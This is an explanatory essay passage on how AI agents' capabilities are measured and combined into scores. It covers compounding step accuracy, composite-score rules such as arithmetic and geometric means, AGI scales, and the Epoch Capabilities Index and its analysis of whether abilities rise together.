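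In Zhao's own analysis, METR's data did not clearly support a falling rate for any model. For five leading models on the first suite, runs from separate batches suggested that the rate rises during a task. On the second suite, the result depended on how METR had obtained the human times. All these inferences assume that a two-hour task behaves like the first two hours of a longer one, which is untestable with METR's data. The apparent rise could also mean that human time is a poor measure of a task's difficulty for an agent. Testing this requires versions of the same task at several lengths.

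### Recovering from errors

In Ord's explanation, any failed step ends the attempt, but agents can often notice and correct mistakes. When METR's researchers read transcripts of failed runs, they found that later models adapted to mistakes much better than an early version of GPT-4, which tended to repeat actions that had not worked.

Recovery alone does not make the failure rate fall over time. If an agent repairs nine in ten of its errors, wherever they occur, only a tenth remain fatal, so its half-life becomes ten times as long but the curve keeps the same shape. The shape changes only if the chance of making or repairing an error depends on how far into the task the agent is. For example, an ordering mistake made in the first week might show up in the next delivery, but there would be no time to fix one made on the last day.

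In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), Sinha and colleagues studied this by making simple tasks longer. To test execution separately from the ability to work out what to do, they gave language models the necessary knowledge and a plan.

The researchers found that accuracy per step fell as the number of steps grew, and that limits on handling long texts did not fully explain the decline. Models made more mistakes when the context contained their own earlier errors, an effect the researchers call self-conditioning, and larger models did not avoid it. Letting a model reason before answering reduced the effect and enabled the model to complete much longer tasks in a single turn.

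These findings conflict with a constant failure rate, and even more with a falling one, at least for the simple tasks in the experiments. Self-conditioning also makes recovery more important. It doesn't affect the outcome of a task that ends at the first error, but an agent that continues after an error still has the error in its context, which makes further mistakes more likely. A harness might therefore help by replacing a failed attempt with a short, correct note.

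Sinha and colleagues also argue that small gains in step accuracy can produce large gains in task length. If steps are independent and each succeeds with probability q, the number an agent can complete with a 50% chance of success is

n = ln 0.5 / ln q

If steps succeed independently and any failure ends the task, an agent that succeeds at 99% of steps has a 50% chance of completing a 69-step task. With 99.5% success per step, it has the same chance on a 138-step task, and with 99.9%, on a 693-step task. Going from 99% to 99.9% would raise the score on a benchmark of single steps by less than one percentage point, while the length of task the agent could complete half the time would grow tenfold.

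### Two hundred steps, twenty of which need memory

The same arithmetic can also work against an agent. Suppose the shop's month of restocking takes 200 steps. Of these, 180 are ordinary, such as reading a price or filling in a form, and 20 require the agent to recall something from earlier, such as the date when the dairy closes. Every step has to succeed. At 99% on each, the agent completes the month 13% of the time:

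0.99^180 × 0.99^20 = 0.164 × 0.818 = 0.134

A new version performs ordinary steps with 99.9% accuracy, but its recall falls to 90%, perhaps because the harness now summarises old messages too aggressively. Its chance of success is

0.999^180 × 0.90^20 = 0.835 × 0.122 = 0.102

The agent now completes the month 10% of the time, down from 13%, even though it makes only a tenth as many mistakes on ordinary steps, which are nine-tenths of the total. Its success rate fell because its recall dropped from 99% to 90%. With 90% recall, it gets all 20 memory steps right only 12% of the time, so even perfect ordinary steps could not make up for the loss. If recall had stayed at 99%, its success rate would have risen to 68%. A test made up entirely of ordinary steps would show a large improvement because it would not measure recall.

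Average accuracy over all 200 steps also gives little warning, because it falls only from 99.0% to 98.9%. The expected number of errors in a month rises only from 2.0 to about 2.2, because there are 1.6 fewer ordinary errors but 1.8 more failures of recall.

The calculation assumes that steps are independent, so that failing to recall one message does not change the chance of recalling the next. In practice, failures may have a common cause. Suppose the agent has a 90% chance of opening its notes at the start of the month, and recalls everything if it does and nothing if it doesn't. Recall is still 90% on average, but the chance of completing the month is now 0.835 × 0.90, or 75%. An evaluator therefore cannot calculate the success rate of a long task from separate step scores without knowing how failures are correlated.

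The calculation also assumes that no error can be repaired. Suppose instead that the agent checks each recalled fact against the original message before acting, and tries once more if the check finds a mistake. If the check catches a share d of the mistakes, never rejects a correct answer, and the second try also succeeds 90% of the time, the accuracy of a memory step becomes

0.90 + 0.10 × d × 0.90

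| Check on memory steps | Accuracy per memory step | Whole month |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 10% |
| Catches half of the mistakes | 94.5% | 27% |
| Catches 80% | 97.2% | 47% |
| Catches all | 99% | 68% |

A single retry with a perfect check undoes the entire loss of recall, but it helps less if the same cause makes both tries fail. For example, if half of the missing facts were never recorded in the agent's notes and the agent has no access to the original messages, retries cannot recover those facts. Recall can then reach at most 95%, and the chance of completing the month at most about 30%.

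Repeating the whole month is a poor substitute for checking each step. With three independent attempts, the agent would have a 27% chance of succeeding at least once, about the same as with a check that catches half of its mistakes, but each failed month would cost the shop money and sales.

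## Combining several dimensions into one profile or score

Once evaluators have measured an agent on several dimensions, they can report the results in three ways. A profile lists every score separately. An average combines the scores into one composite score, so strength on one dimension makes up for weakness on another. A minimum rule uses the lowest score, or requires the agent to reach a set level on every dimension.

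The choice of how to combine the dimensions can change which agent looks better. Suppose one agent scores 0.9 on duration, memory, autonomy and population-level learning but only 0.1 on embodiment, while another scores 0.6 on all five.

| Rule | First agent | Second agent |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 0.74 | 0.60 |
| Geometric mean | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Minimum | 0.10 | 0.60 |

The arithmetic mean adds the five scores and divides by five. The geometric mean multiplies them and takes the fifth root, so the first agent gets (0.9⁴ × 0.1)^(1/5) = 0.58. This agent wins clearly by the arithmetic mean, loses narrowly by the geometric mean and loses badly by the third rule.

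The rules disagree here because each agent is better than the other on at least one dimension. If one agent were at least as good on every dimension, no rule would rank it lower. A profile shows the result on each dimension without determining which agent is better overall. That is fine for an owner who knows what the job requires, but it doesn't produce a ranking of twenty agents.

### What each rule assumes

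With the arithmetic mean, a gain of 0.1 on any dimension raises the score by the same amount. Raising the first agent's embodiment from 0.1 to 0.2 adds 0.02 to its score, and so does raising its memory from 0.9 to 1.0. With the geometric mean, the effect depends on the proportional gain, so the same change in embodiment raises the score from 0.58 to 0.67, while the change in memory raises it only to 0.59. A zero on any dimension makes the geometric mean zero.

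Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, treats these rules as members of one family:

M_p = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + s_n^p) / n)^(1/p)

Here s₁ to s_n are the scores on n dimensions, and p sets how much high scores can offset low ones. At p = 1 the formula gives the arithmetic mean. As p approaches 0 it approaches the geometric mean, and at p = −1 it gives the harmonic mean, which is 0.35 for the first agent. As p falls further, the result approaches the lowest score.

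The right rule for combining scores depends on how the parts of the work fit together. If a person can take over the part an agent does badly, something like the arithmetic mean is reasonable. A rule based on multiplication is more accurate when every step has to succeed, as in the month of restocking, where poor recall cancelled the gains on ordinary steps.

The stricter rules also have practical drawbacks. The geometric mean is very sensitive to low scores, which are often hard to measure precisely. If the first agent's embodiment score were 0.12 instead of 0.10, that agent would rank just above the second. The minimum, as Fourati points out, doesn't change when any dimension other than the weakest improves. Random error also lowers it. The second agent's true score is 0.60 on all five dimensions, but if each is measured with a standard error of 0.05, the lowest measured score will average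 about 0.54.

### The Autonomous AI Scale

*An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (Chojecki, 2025) uses all three approaches. Its Autonomous AI Scale reports ten dimensions, combines them with a weighted geometric mean using default weights, and sets default minimum scores for each level. The title refers to the Kardashev scale, which ranks civilisations by how much energy they can use.

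| Dimension | What it measures | Weight | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Actions without interruption | 1 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| Generality | Share of task families done well enough | 1 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Planning | Length of the chains of dependent steps completed | 1 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| Memory | Retention over days and retrieval of stored facts | 1 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
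| Tool economy | Use of the necessary tools, including after they change | 1 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| Self-revision | Gains from changes the agent makes to itself | 1.5 | above 0 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Coordination | Advantage of several agents over one on the same budget | 1 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Embodiment | Success and safety with a physical robot | 0.5 | optional | optional | optional |
| World model | Accuracy of the probabilities the agent states | 1 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.85 |
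| Economic throughput | Good-enough tasks completed per dollar | 1 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.80 |

Tasks per dollar and days of retention have no common unit, so Chojecki first converts each raw result r to a number between 0 and 1:

x = (r − L) / (U − L)

L and U are lower and upper reference points. Results below L count as 0 and those above U count as 1. If L is 40% and U is 90%, a raw result of 60% becomes 0.4. Chojecki suggests using the performance of a well-tuned single agent for L and that of a team of experts for U.

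### Formulas for autonomy, memory and embodiment

The raw autonomy score is the average, over all tasks, of

min(a / H, 1)

where a is the number of actions the agent takes without interruption and H is a cap that stops very long runs from inflating the score. With a cap of 50, three tasks with 20, 50 and 80 uninterrupted actions give 0.4, 1 and 1, or 0.8 on average.

This formula ignores whether the agent completes the task. An agent that takes 50 useless actions gets the full score for that task, while one that correctly places an order in ten actions gets 0.2. Chojecki also asks evaluators to report the share of tasks completed without human intervention, and that share would be a better basis for the score.

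For memory, the evaluator tests the agent after different delays and fits a curve in which performance decays at a rate λ per day. The raw score is

M = ½ (e^(−λ/λ_max) + recall)

Here λ_max is the fastest acceptable forgetting rate, and recall is the share of logged facts the agent retrieves. Suppose the shop's agent loses half its performance in 14 days, and the evaluator accepts a half-life as short as seven days. Then λ is half of λ_max, and the first term is e^(−0.5), or 0.61. If the agent retrieves 80% of the logged facts, its raw memory score is 0.70. Because the formula averages its two parts, an agent that retains almost none of its performance but retrieves every logged fact still gets about 0.5.

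Embodiment is stricter, with three factors multiplied together:

E = (success × safety × transfer)^(1/3)

Success is the share of physical trials in which the robot completes its task. Transfer is 1 minus the gap between its success rates in simulation and in reality. Safety starts at 1 and loses 0.25 for each near miss per 100 hours, 1 for each minor incident and 5 for each major one. A single critical incident reduces it to zero.

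Suppose a robot succeeds in 90% of simulated trials and 70% of physical ones, and has four near misses and one minor incident in 1,000 hours. Its transfer score is 0.8. It has 0.4 near misses and 0.1 minor incidents per 100 hours, so its safety score is 0.8. E is about 0.77.

The safety weights conflict with another part of the paper. In its section on robots, level 2 allows up to one minor incident per 100 hours and requires an embodiment score of at least 0.6. But one minor incident per 100 hours makes the safety score zero, which makes the embodiment score zero too. Chojecki describes the numbers in that section as illustrative, but evaluators would have to resolve the conflict before using them.

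### From ten scores to a level

The composite score is

C = (x₁^w₁ × x₂^w₂ × … × x₁₀^w₁₀)^(1/W)

where the w's are the weights and W is their sum. For agents that work only with software, Chojecki sets the weight of embodiment to zero. Any positive number to the power of zero is 1, so embodiment then has no effect on the result. For robots its weight is 1.25.

To reach a level, an agent must pass every threshold and some additional tests. Its level doesn't depend directly on C. At level 2, for example, the agent must keep improving for at least seven days. It must also keep at least 80% of its original composite score, without human repairs, for seven days while evaluators change the interfaces of its tools. Level 3, "Baby AGI", also requires the agent to find and install a new tool that improves its results, and the improvement must disappear when evaluators remove the tool. (AGI, or artificial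 general intelligence, is roughly AI with the breadth of human ability.) Level 4 is "Full AGI" and level 5 is superintelligence.

The composite score cannot distinguish between agents below level 2. Chojecki's definitions of levels 0 and 1 set self-revision to zero, so every agent at those levels has a composite score of zero, from a simple script to a capable assistant. The choice of reference points causes a similar problem, because an agent that matches but does not beat the well-tuned baseline on one weighted dimension scores zero on that dimension and therefore zero overall, however good it is at everything else.

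Chojecki also proves that a level 3 agent will reach level 5 given a finite amount of further resources. The proof assumes that every dimension below its threshold keeps rising at some minimum rate, so much of the conclusion is already in the assumptions. The proof gives no reason to expect real agents to improve that way.

### Evidence from real agents

Chojecki demonstrates the formula with synthetic numbers for four imaginary agents and did not test any real ones. The composite scores don't fit the formula. "Agentic LLM" has a self-revision score of zero, so the formula gives a composite of zero, but the paper lists 0.40. With the weights for software agents, the two strongest should score about 0.44 and 0.55, but the table lists 0.47 and 0.59.

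*The Geometry of Benchmarks* (Chojecki, 2025), a follow-up, also contains no data. Its main result is a profile, and a single score is optional. An agent's score for each family of abilities is its worst result on any set of tests in that family, and each level again has a minimum for every family. An agent that scores 0.8, 0.7 and 0.3 on three memory tests would get 0.3 for memory. This discourages evaluators from picking flattering tests, but a single faulty test can determine the result. Extra tests can lower an agent's score but never raise it, so comparisons are fair only between agents that took the same tests.

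No one appears to have evaluated real agents on Chojecki's scale since. *The Autonomous Agency Scale* (2026), a separate scale with a similar name, grades six real systems on seven dimensions, such as persistence over time and forming goals. It grades each system once while working and once while idle, and averages each set of grades. Claude Code gets 2.29 when working but 0.57 when idle, because it does almost nothing between tasks.

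The highest scores, 3.71 and 3.86, went to Airi, whose own developer assessed it. The other five grades are provisional and are based on the systems' documentation. The results are therefore mostly judgments about what products are supposed to do, and they can't substitute for tests.

### A Definition of AGI

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) presents the best-known composite with scores for real models. It defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. To measure this, it adapts the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human mental abilities that psychologists developed from a century of test results. Each of ten domains counts for 10% of the total score.

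| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

The total score more than doubled, but the score for storing new long-term memories stayed at zero. The score for retrieving knowledge already in the model didn't improve either. Both models lost points there because they often made things up.

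The framework describes tasks with examples and has no fixed set of questions. Anyone can judge whether a system can do the tasks, so different people may arrive at different totals. Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately leave out physical skills, and they don't measure how long an agent can work or how well it works without supervision. Of the five dimensions in the shop example, only memory has domains of its own.

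These scores are now mainly of historical interest. In August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues' website for the paper still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, and there seems to be no official score for any 2026 model. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (November 2026) still took its figures from the original table.

Anyone rescoring an agent would have to decide whether its saved notes count as long-term memory. Hendrycks and colleagues regard large context windows and external search as workarounds that hide a lack of real memory. They think real memory might be a module that continually adjusts the model's weights. But one of their sample questions asks the system to recall a grocery list, which an agent could do by opening a file. Two people could therefore give the same agent totals up to ten points apart.

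### GPT-5 under other rules

Fourati applied different averages to the same domain scores, using an earlier version of the table in which GPT-5 scored 58%. GPT-5 falls to 16% with the geometric mean and to zero with the harmonic mean.

Strictly, the geometric mean should also be zero, because one domain score is zero. Fourati avoids this by replacing zeros with a tiny positive number, and the 16% result depends heavily on that number. Making it a thousand times smaller would halve the result, while counting a zero as 1% would raise GPT-5's score to about 39%.

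For the same reason, a small improvement in memory can change the result greatly. Fourati simulates a successor that scores 30% on memory storage and otherwise matches GPT-5. Its arithmetic mean is three points higher, but its geometric mean is about 55% by Fourati's formula. Some of this jump may be justified, since an agent that remembers a little is much more useful than one that remembers nothing, but most of it comes from the tiny number that replaced GPT-5's zero in the calculation.

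Fourati prefers to average the results over all values of p from −1 to 1, which gives 24% for GPT-5 and 7% for GPT-4. In support, Fourati notes that these figures are close to the models' scores on hard reasoning tests, such as GPT-5's 10% to 18% on ARC-AGI-2 and GPT-4's 6% on BIG-Bench Extra Hard. This is weak evidence, because each model is compared on a different test and there is no reason to expect a percentage on a reasoning test to equal a percentage of general intelligence.

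### Weights and reference points

Equal weights are a choice too, even though they look neutral. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects that a system with 90% on speed and nothing on long-term memory would get nine points towards AGI for its speed. Hendrycks and colleagues agree that other weights could be reasonable. They warn that a system with 90% overall and no long-term memory would have a kind of amnesia, and they recommend reporting the whole profile.

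In the two-agent example, the first agent has the higher arithmetic mean unless embodiment gets more than 37.5% of the total weight. It has the higher geometric mean unless embodiment gets more than about 18%. Equal weights give each dimension 20%, so a small change in the weights can change which agent has the higher geometric mean. Chojecki's default weights would give embodiment 5%, and the weights for robots would give it about 11%.

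The reference points can also reverse a ranking. If the evaluators triple the target for every dimension except embodiment, the first agent's scores on those dimensions fall from 0.9 to 0.3, and the second agent's fall from 0.6 to 0.2. The arithmetic means are now 0.26 and 0.28, so the second agent ranks first although neither agent has changed.

The geometric mean is more robust to changes in a target. Tripling a target divides both agents' scores on that dimension by three, so their order stays the same. This advantage holds only if the lower reference point is zero and no result reaches the upper one. Chojecki's lower reference points are not generally zero, so the advantage is lost.

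### Overlapping dimensions

When two dimensions depend on the same ability, that ability counts for more than its official weight. In the shop, for example, a poor memory lowers both the duration and memory scores. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge similar overlaps among their domains, such as understanding a film, which requires sight, hearing and working memory.

Researchers also divide abilities in different ways. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* sorts eight of the ten domains into two groups, roughly accumulated knowledge and flexible thinking, and leaves out sight and hearing. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026), a framework for interpreting AI performance, starts from the same psychological theory but keeps only five domains.

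Some tests divide AI abilities in the same way as human ones, using questions adapted from psychology. Psychologists have validated the original tests on people, but it is unknown whether the adapted questions measure the same abilities in machines, according to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), an audit of definitions of AGI. For example, a person needs a good memory to recite a long list, but an agent may have the list in its prompt. The audit concludes that developers should disclose how they adapted and weighted the tests, even if the underlying theory is sound.

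### When a missing body doesn't matter

An agent that only does accounts doesn't need a body, so a score that includes embodiment would rank it below a mediocre robot that is worse at accounting. Chojecki avoids this by giving embodiment zero weight for software agents, and Hendrycks and colleagues avoid it by excluding physical skills. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* handles it by averaging cognitive abilities separately.

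But leaving out a dimension changes what the score means. Without embodiment, the first agent in the example scores 0.9 and the second 0.6 under every rule. That comparison suits the shop's purchasing but not the stockroom. An evaluator should decide which dimensions matter before seeing the results. Otherwise a developer could call any weakness irrelevant to the intended use.

### The case for a single score

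Defenders of composite scores can accept most of these objections and still want one number, because people who follow AI progress or choose among dozens of models will summarise a profile in their heads anyway, with weights that nobody can inspect. In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, Khoja and Hiscott (2025) use the total to argue that AI is about halfway to AGI and that most of the remaining work is ordinary research and engineering.

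This claim shows both the appeal of a single score and its main danger. The last 43 points may be much harder to gain than the first 57, because the scoring doesn't make each point equally difficult. Khoja, who co-wrote *A Definition of AGI*, gives a 50% chance of a score of at least 95 by the end of 2028 and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. In a later note, Khoja said newer models had made him more confident, but he didn't give a new score for them.

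Publishing the weights and the separate scores answers part of the criticism, because anyone who disagrees can calculate another total. Fourati rescored GPT-5 this way, without testing it again. In their study of agent teams, Kim and colleagues used the published equal-weight formula of Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index to reconstruct scores for models without a published index score, though they advise caution with these values. The Epoch Capabilities Index instead estimates its scores statistically from benchmark results.

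Minimum levels are easiest to defend when they come from a particular job. A shop with staff to unpack deliveries might require 0.7 on duration and memory, 0.5 on autonomy and nothing on embodiment, in which case only the first agent passes. A shop without staff might require 0.5 on everything except population-level learning, and then only the second agent passes. The owner can then compare the agents that pass by price or average score.

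The minimums should allow for measurement error. Suppose an agent's true score is exactly at the minimum on each of five dimensions. If the errors are independent and equally likely to go either way, the agent has a one in two chance of passing each test but only a one in 32 chance of passing all five. An owner who can't risk using a bad agent might accept this low pass rate and require each confidence interval to lie entirely above the minimum. An owner who can supervise closely could instead retest agents that narrowly fail.

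## Statistical comparisons: whether abilities rise together

The weights in a composite score matter less if abilities rise together. If every model that is better at programming is also better at remembering, planning and controlling a robot, any sensible weights give nearly the same ranking, and one number may be enough. Otherwise, a single score can hide a weakness that makes an agent unsuitable for a job. Researchers study whether abilities rise together by comparing many models' scores on many benchmarks.

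Psychologists have long asked whether people's abilities rise together. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, points out that psychologists use "general intelligence" to describe correlations between abilities, not the number of abilities someone has. In this sense, a model could be good at a hundred things without having general intelligence, if it were good at each for a separate reason.

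### How the ECI is estimated

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gives each model one score for general capability. Epoch AI's *Overview* of the index puts the number of benchmarks it combines at 41. Few models have taken all of them, so a simple average would reward models that happened to take the easy ones. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes the solution, which comes from educational testing, where examiners need to compare students who sat different exams. The central formula is

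P = σ(a(C − D))

Here P is the score Epoch AI expects a model to get on a benchmark, C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is the slope, which determines how quickly scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. The curve has the same shape as METR's, but Epoch AI infers difficulty from the models' results, while METR measures it by how long people need to complete a task.

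Epoch AI illustrates the slope with WeirdML (unusual machine learning problems) and ARC-AGI (visual puzzles), two benchmarks of equal difficulty (145.4).

| | WeirdML (a = 0.08) | ARC-AGI (a = 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at ECI 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at ECI 145 | 49% | 48% |
| Expected score at ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |
| ECI points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

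ARC-AGI separates models with similar capability better, but it is useful over a narrower range.

A model that has taken two benchmarks makes it possible to compare models that took only one of them. Suppose models A and B score 20% and 50% on one test. B and a newer model, C, then take a harder test and score 20% and 50% respectively. Both tests have a slope of 0.1. On this curve, a model that scores 50% is level with the test's difficulty, and one that scores 20% is 13.9 points below it. B is therefore 13.9 points above A, and C is 27.7 points above A. The formula predicts that A would score about 6% on the harder test, which it never took.

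Epoch AI estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes at once and reports a 90% interval for each model. It includes only models with at least four benchmark scores between 10% and 90%, because scores near either end provide little information about a model's capability. It then scales the estimates so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet is at 130 and GPT-5 is at 150. Epoch AI notes that only differences between models' scores on this scale are meaningful, and that old models' scores may change as new results arrive.

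A gain of ten points is equally impressive anywhere on the scale only if the assumed curve has the right shape. Another S-shaped formula could fit the same results while stretching one part of the scale and compressing another.

### Frontier scores

The table shows some of the models that held the highest score when they came out, according to Epoch AI.

| Model | Released | ECI | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
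| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | 120.8–130.1 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 140.9–143.7 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | fixed |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 153.1 | 151.3–155.1 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | March 2026 | 158.6 | 156.1–161.2 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.7 | 159.0–164.9 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 159.3–165.8 |

In September 2026, Epoch AI gave GPT-6 Astra a score of 167. The order of models with similar scores is uncertain. For example, Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.5 Pro, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored within 1.5 points of one another, and their uncertainty intervals overlap almost completely.

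Since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first models trained to reason at length before answering, the highest score has risen by about 14 points a year. Among models without such training, it rose by about 6 points a year. At 14 points a year, the best models would go from 20% to 80% in about 11 months on a benchmark as steep as ARC-AGI, and in two and a half years on one as shallow as WeirdML.

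### A general dimension and a "Claude" dimension

The ECI formula produces a single number for each model whether or not abilities are separate, so the index alone is not evidence for a single ability. Epoch AI says the scores it predicts are close to the actual ones, which is better evidence. A method that can find several dimensions provides another check.

Principal component analysis is such a method. It looks for the weighted sum of benchmark scores that accounts for as much of the variation between models as possible, then for further sums, each uncorrelated with the ones before. If n benchmarks have equal variation and every pair has the same correlation r (zero or more), the first component's share of the variation is

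(1 + (n − 1)r) / n

With ten unrelated benchmarks, the share is 10%. It rises to about 50% if every pair has a correlation of 0.45, and to 100% if all ten put the models in the same order with the same relative gaps between them.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applies this method to the data behind the ECI, which then covered 39 benchmarks. The analysis kept benchmarks created in 2023 or later and models with at least eight scores, using the best score where a model had several reasoning settings. The first component accounted for about half of the variation. All of its weights were positive, so a model that scores high on it tends to do well on all the benchmarks. The largest weights were similar in size, ranging from 0.30 for GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, to 0.19 for the hardest tier of the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath.

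The second component separates models that are good at working as agents from models that are good at vision and advanced maths. It has positive weights for The Agent Company (0.42), which simulates office work; OSUniverse (0.37) and OSWorld (0.35), which test computer use; and a factory-building game (0.33). Its negative weights include VideoMME (−0.35), which tests video understanding, and the hardest tier of FrontierMath (−0.26). The five models with the highest scores on this component were all Claude models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4, and the five with the lowest were all from OpenAI. Epoch AI thinks this reflects Anthropic's focus on coding agents.

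Epoch AI tested the components by comparing their sizes with those of components in random data of the same shape. The second component was only borderline significant, and the remaining ones were no larger than chance would produce. Other separate abilities may still exist, because a small set of models can reveal only large differences.

Epoch AI filled in missing scores using the five most similar cases, which may also make the data look simpler than they are. If a model is unusually weak on a benchmark it was never tested on, this method will probably give it an ordinary score.

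Other researchers have found different numbers of dimensions. According to *ADELE technical blog*, a 2023 study by Burnell and colleagues found three factors in language models' scores (reasoning, comprehension and language modelling), while a study by Ilić that year found only one. The blog attributes such conflicts partly to the choice of tests, since an analysis can show how abilities are related only if the tests cover most of the relevant ones.

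Including more models in a study reduces the effect of chance but doesn't make up for abilities that the benchmarks don't measure. *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) analyses more than 4,000 models from a public leaderboard using confirmatory factor analysis, in which researchers first specify which benchmarks should measure which ability and then check how well the scores fit. Even a sample this large can't show whether reasoning and embodiment rise together if no benchmark on the leaderboard requires a body.

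### When shared growth looks like a shared ability

Among schoolchildren of all ages, those with bigger feet know more words, but only because foot size and vocabulary both increase with age. Correlations between benchmark scores have the same problem, because newer models are better at almost everything.

Suppose evaluators test equal numbers of models from 2023 and 2026 on memory and on robot control. The newer models score 40 points higher on both, on average. Within each year, scores vary with a standard deviation of 10 points, and a model that is good at one ability is no more likely to be good at the other. The correlation across all the models is then

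r = variance between years / total variance = 20² / (20² + 10²) = 0.8

The 20 in the formula is the distance of each year's average from the overall average. The correlation would be zero among the 2026 models alone, even though the correlation of 0.8 across all years looks like strong evidence of a common ability. If five separate abilities behaved this way, the first principal component would account for 84% of the variation.

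Epoch AI finds a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks. Rank correlations compare only the order of the models. METR's time horizons, for example, cover models from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, and almost any test would put models from such different years in the same order. Fiction.liveBench, which tests comprehension of long stories, covers only models released since December 2024, so its ranking is more likely to differ from those of other benchmarks. Epoch AI warns that wide time ranges help explain some of the high correlations between benchmarks on which current models differ.

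Correlations with the ECI itself are even higher, with a median of 0.90, but Epoch AI calculates the ECI from these same benchmarks. The correlations range from 0.46 to 0.96, so the index represents some benchmarks much better than others.

One remedy is to compare only models released at about the same time. Claude Fable 5.2 came second both in Artificial Analysis' humanoid test and in single attempts on ShellBench, but twelfth on Vending-Bench 2, so its rank on the first two tests would have been a poor predictor of its rank on the third. One model is weak evidence, particularly as the tests included different competitors and used different harnesses, but evaluators could make the same comparison with twenty current models.

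Comparing similar models also has a drawback, because random error makes up more of the variation when the models differ less. If half of the remaining variation on each of two tests is noise, even perfectly correlated abilities will show a correlation of only 0.5. Researchers therefore need repeated runs before they can conclude from a weak correlation among current models that the abilities are separate.

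### One ability or many investments

Even a correlation that passes these checks has two possible explanations, which Epoch AI calls the "deep" and "contingent" worlds. In the deep world, one underlying ability determines how well a model does at tasks that look unrelated, so improving it makes the model better at all of them. In the contingent world, each ability takes separate work, but customers want models that can do many things, so developers fund the work on all of them.

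Benchmark scores look much the same in the deep and contingent worlds. They would differ if developers stopped investing in one ability, which would keep improving with the rest in the deep world but stall in the contingent one.

Epoch AI sees the Claude dimension as a little evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic's work on coding agents did not make its models exceptional at advanced maths. Developers' heavy spending on training data for particular industries is stronger evidence, but it isn't conclusive, because training on one industry's tasks may also improve performance on others.

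A direct test would be to find an unusual benchmark that models have not trained for and check whether scores on it follow the general dimension. This is hard for outsiders, because only the developers know what was in the training data. Benchmarks also attract attention when the best models do badly on them, so the well-known ones are not a fair sample of possible tests.

### Time horizons in other fields

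Correlations show whether abilities rise together, but not whether they have reached the same level. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the time-horizon measure to fields such as science questions, computer use and self-driving, where the available data were less detailed than in the software study. METR warns that the result for any single benchmark is fairly noisy, but says the results together suggest a trend similar to the one in software.

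The levels differed far more. In preliminary results, when the best models had a software horizon of about an hour and a half, their horizon for operating a computer through its screen was about a minute, roughly 100 times shorter. Horizons for science questions, maths contests, video understanding and Tesla's self-driving system were roughly similar to the software horizon. The short horizon for computer use fits the scores at the time on OSWorld, where tasks take people a median of just under two minutes and the best agents completed a little over 40% of them.

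A hundredfold gap equals 6.6 doublings, so computer use stays almost four years behind software if both horizons double every seven months, and more than two years behind if both double every four months. On a logarithmic chart, the two lines would be parallel and perfectly correlated. But an employer who used the software horizon to estimate the horizon for office work on a screen would always be wrong by a factor of 100.

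This gap alone doesn't refute a common ability, because the ECI formula can account for a field that is hard for every model by giving its benchmarks a high D. The formula fails when one model does better in software and another does better at computer use, as with the Claude dimension.

Agents have since become much better at using computers. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, taking about 40 minutes per task in a simulation of its working speed, compared with 65.7% and about 75 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. These are the developer's own figures. The 2025 score of about 40% came from an older version of the benchmark, so the rise doesn't measure progress on a fixed set of tasks. The times show how long the agents ran, so they don't give a time horizon.

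METR still expects time horizons to differ greatly between fields. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* predicts that they will span several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks.

Epoch AI also publishes separate indexes for maths, software engineering and cybersecurity, which show a model's relative strengths. A model with a general score of 155 and a maths score of 160, for example, does as well in maths as one would expect from a model with a general score of 160. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* explains that the calculation scales each index to rise at the same overall pace as the general one, so the indexes can't show whether one field is advancing faster than another.

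### Abilities missing from the data

The general ECI contains almost no cybersecurity benchmarks, so a model could become much better or worse at breaking into computers with hardly any effect on its ECI. To calculate a separate cybersecurity index, Epoch AI had to add 34 cybersecurity benchmarks.

The 0.73 median correlation is also no evidence that memory across sessions, embodiment or population-level learning rises with the other abilities. The twelve benchmarks that carry 80% of the weight in Epoch AI's first component consist of questions, mathematics, programming, design and games. None requires a model to remember an earlier session, move a physical object or learn from another agent.

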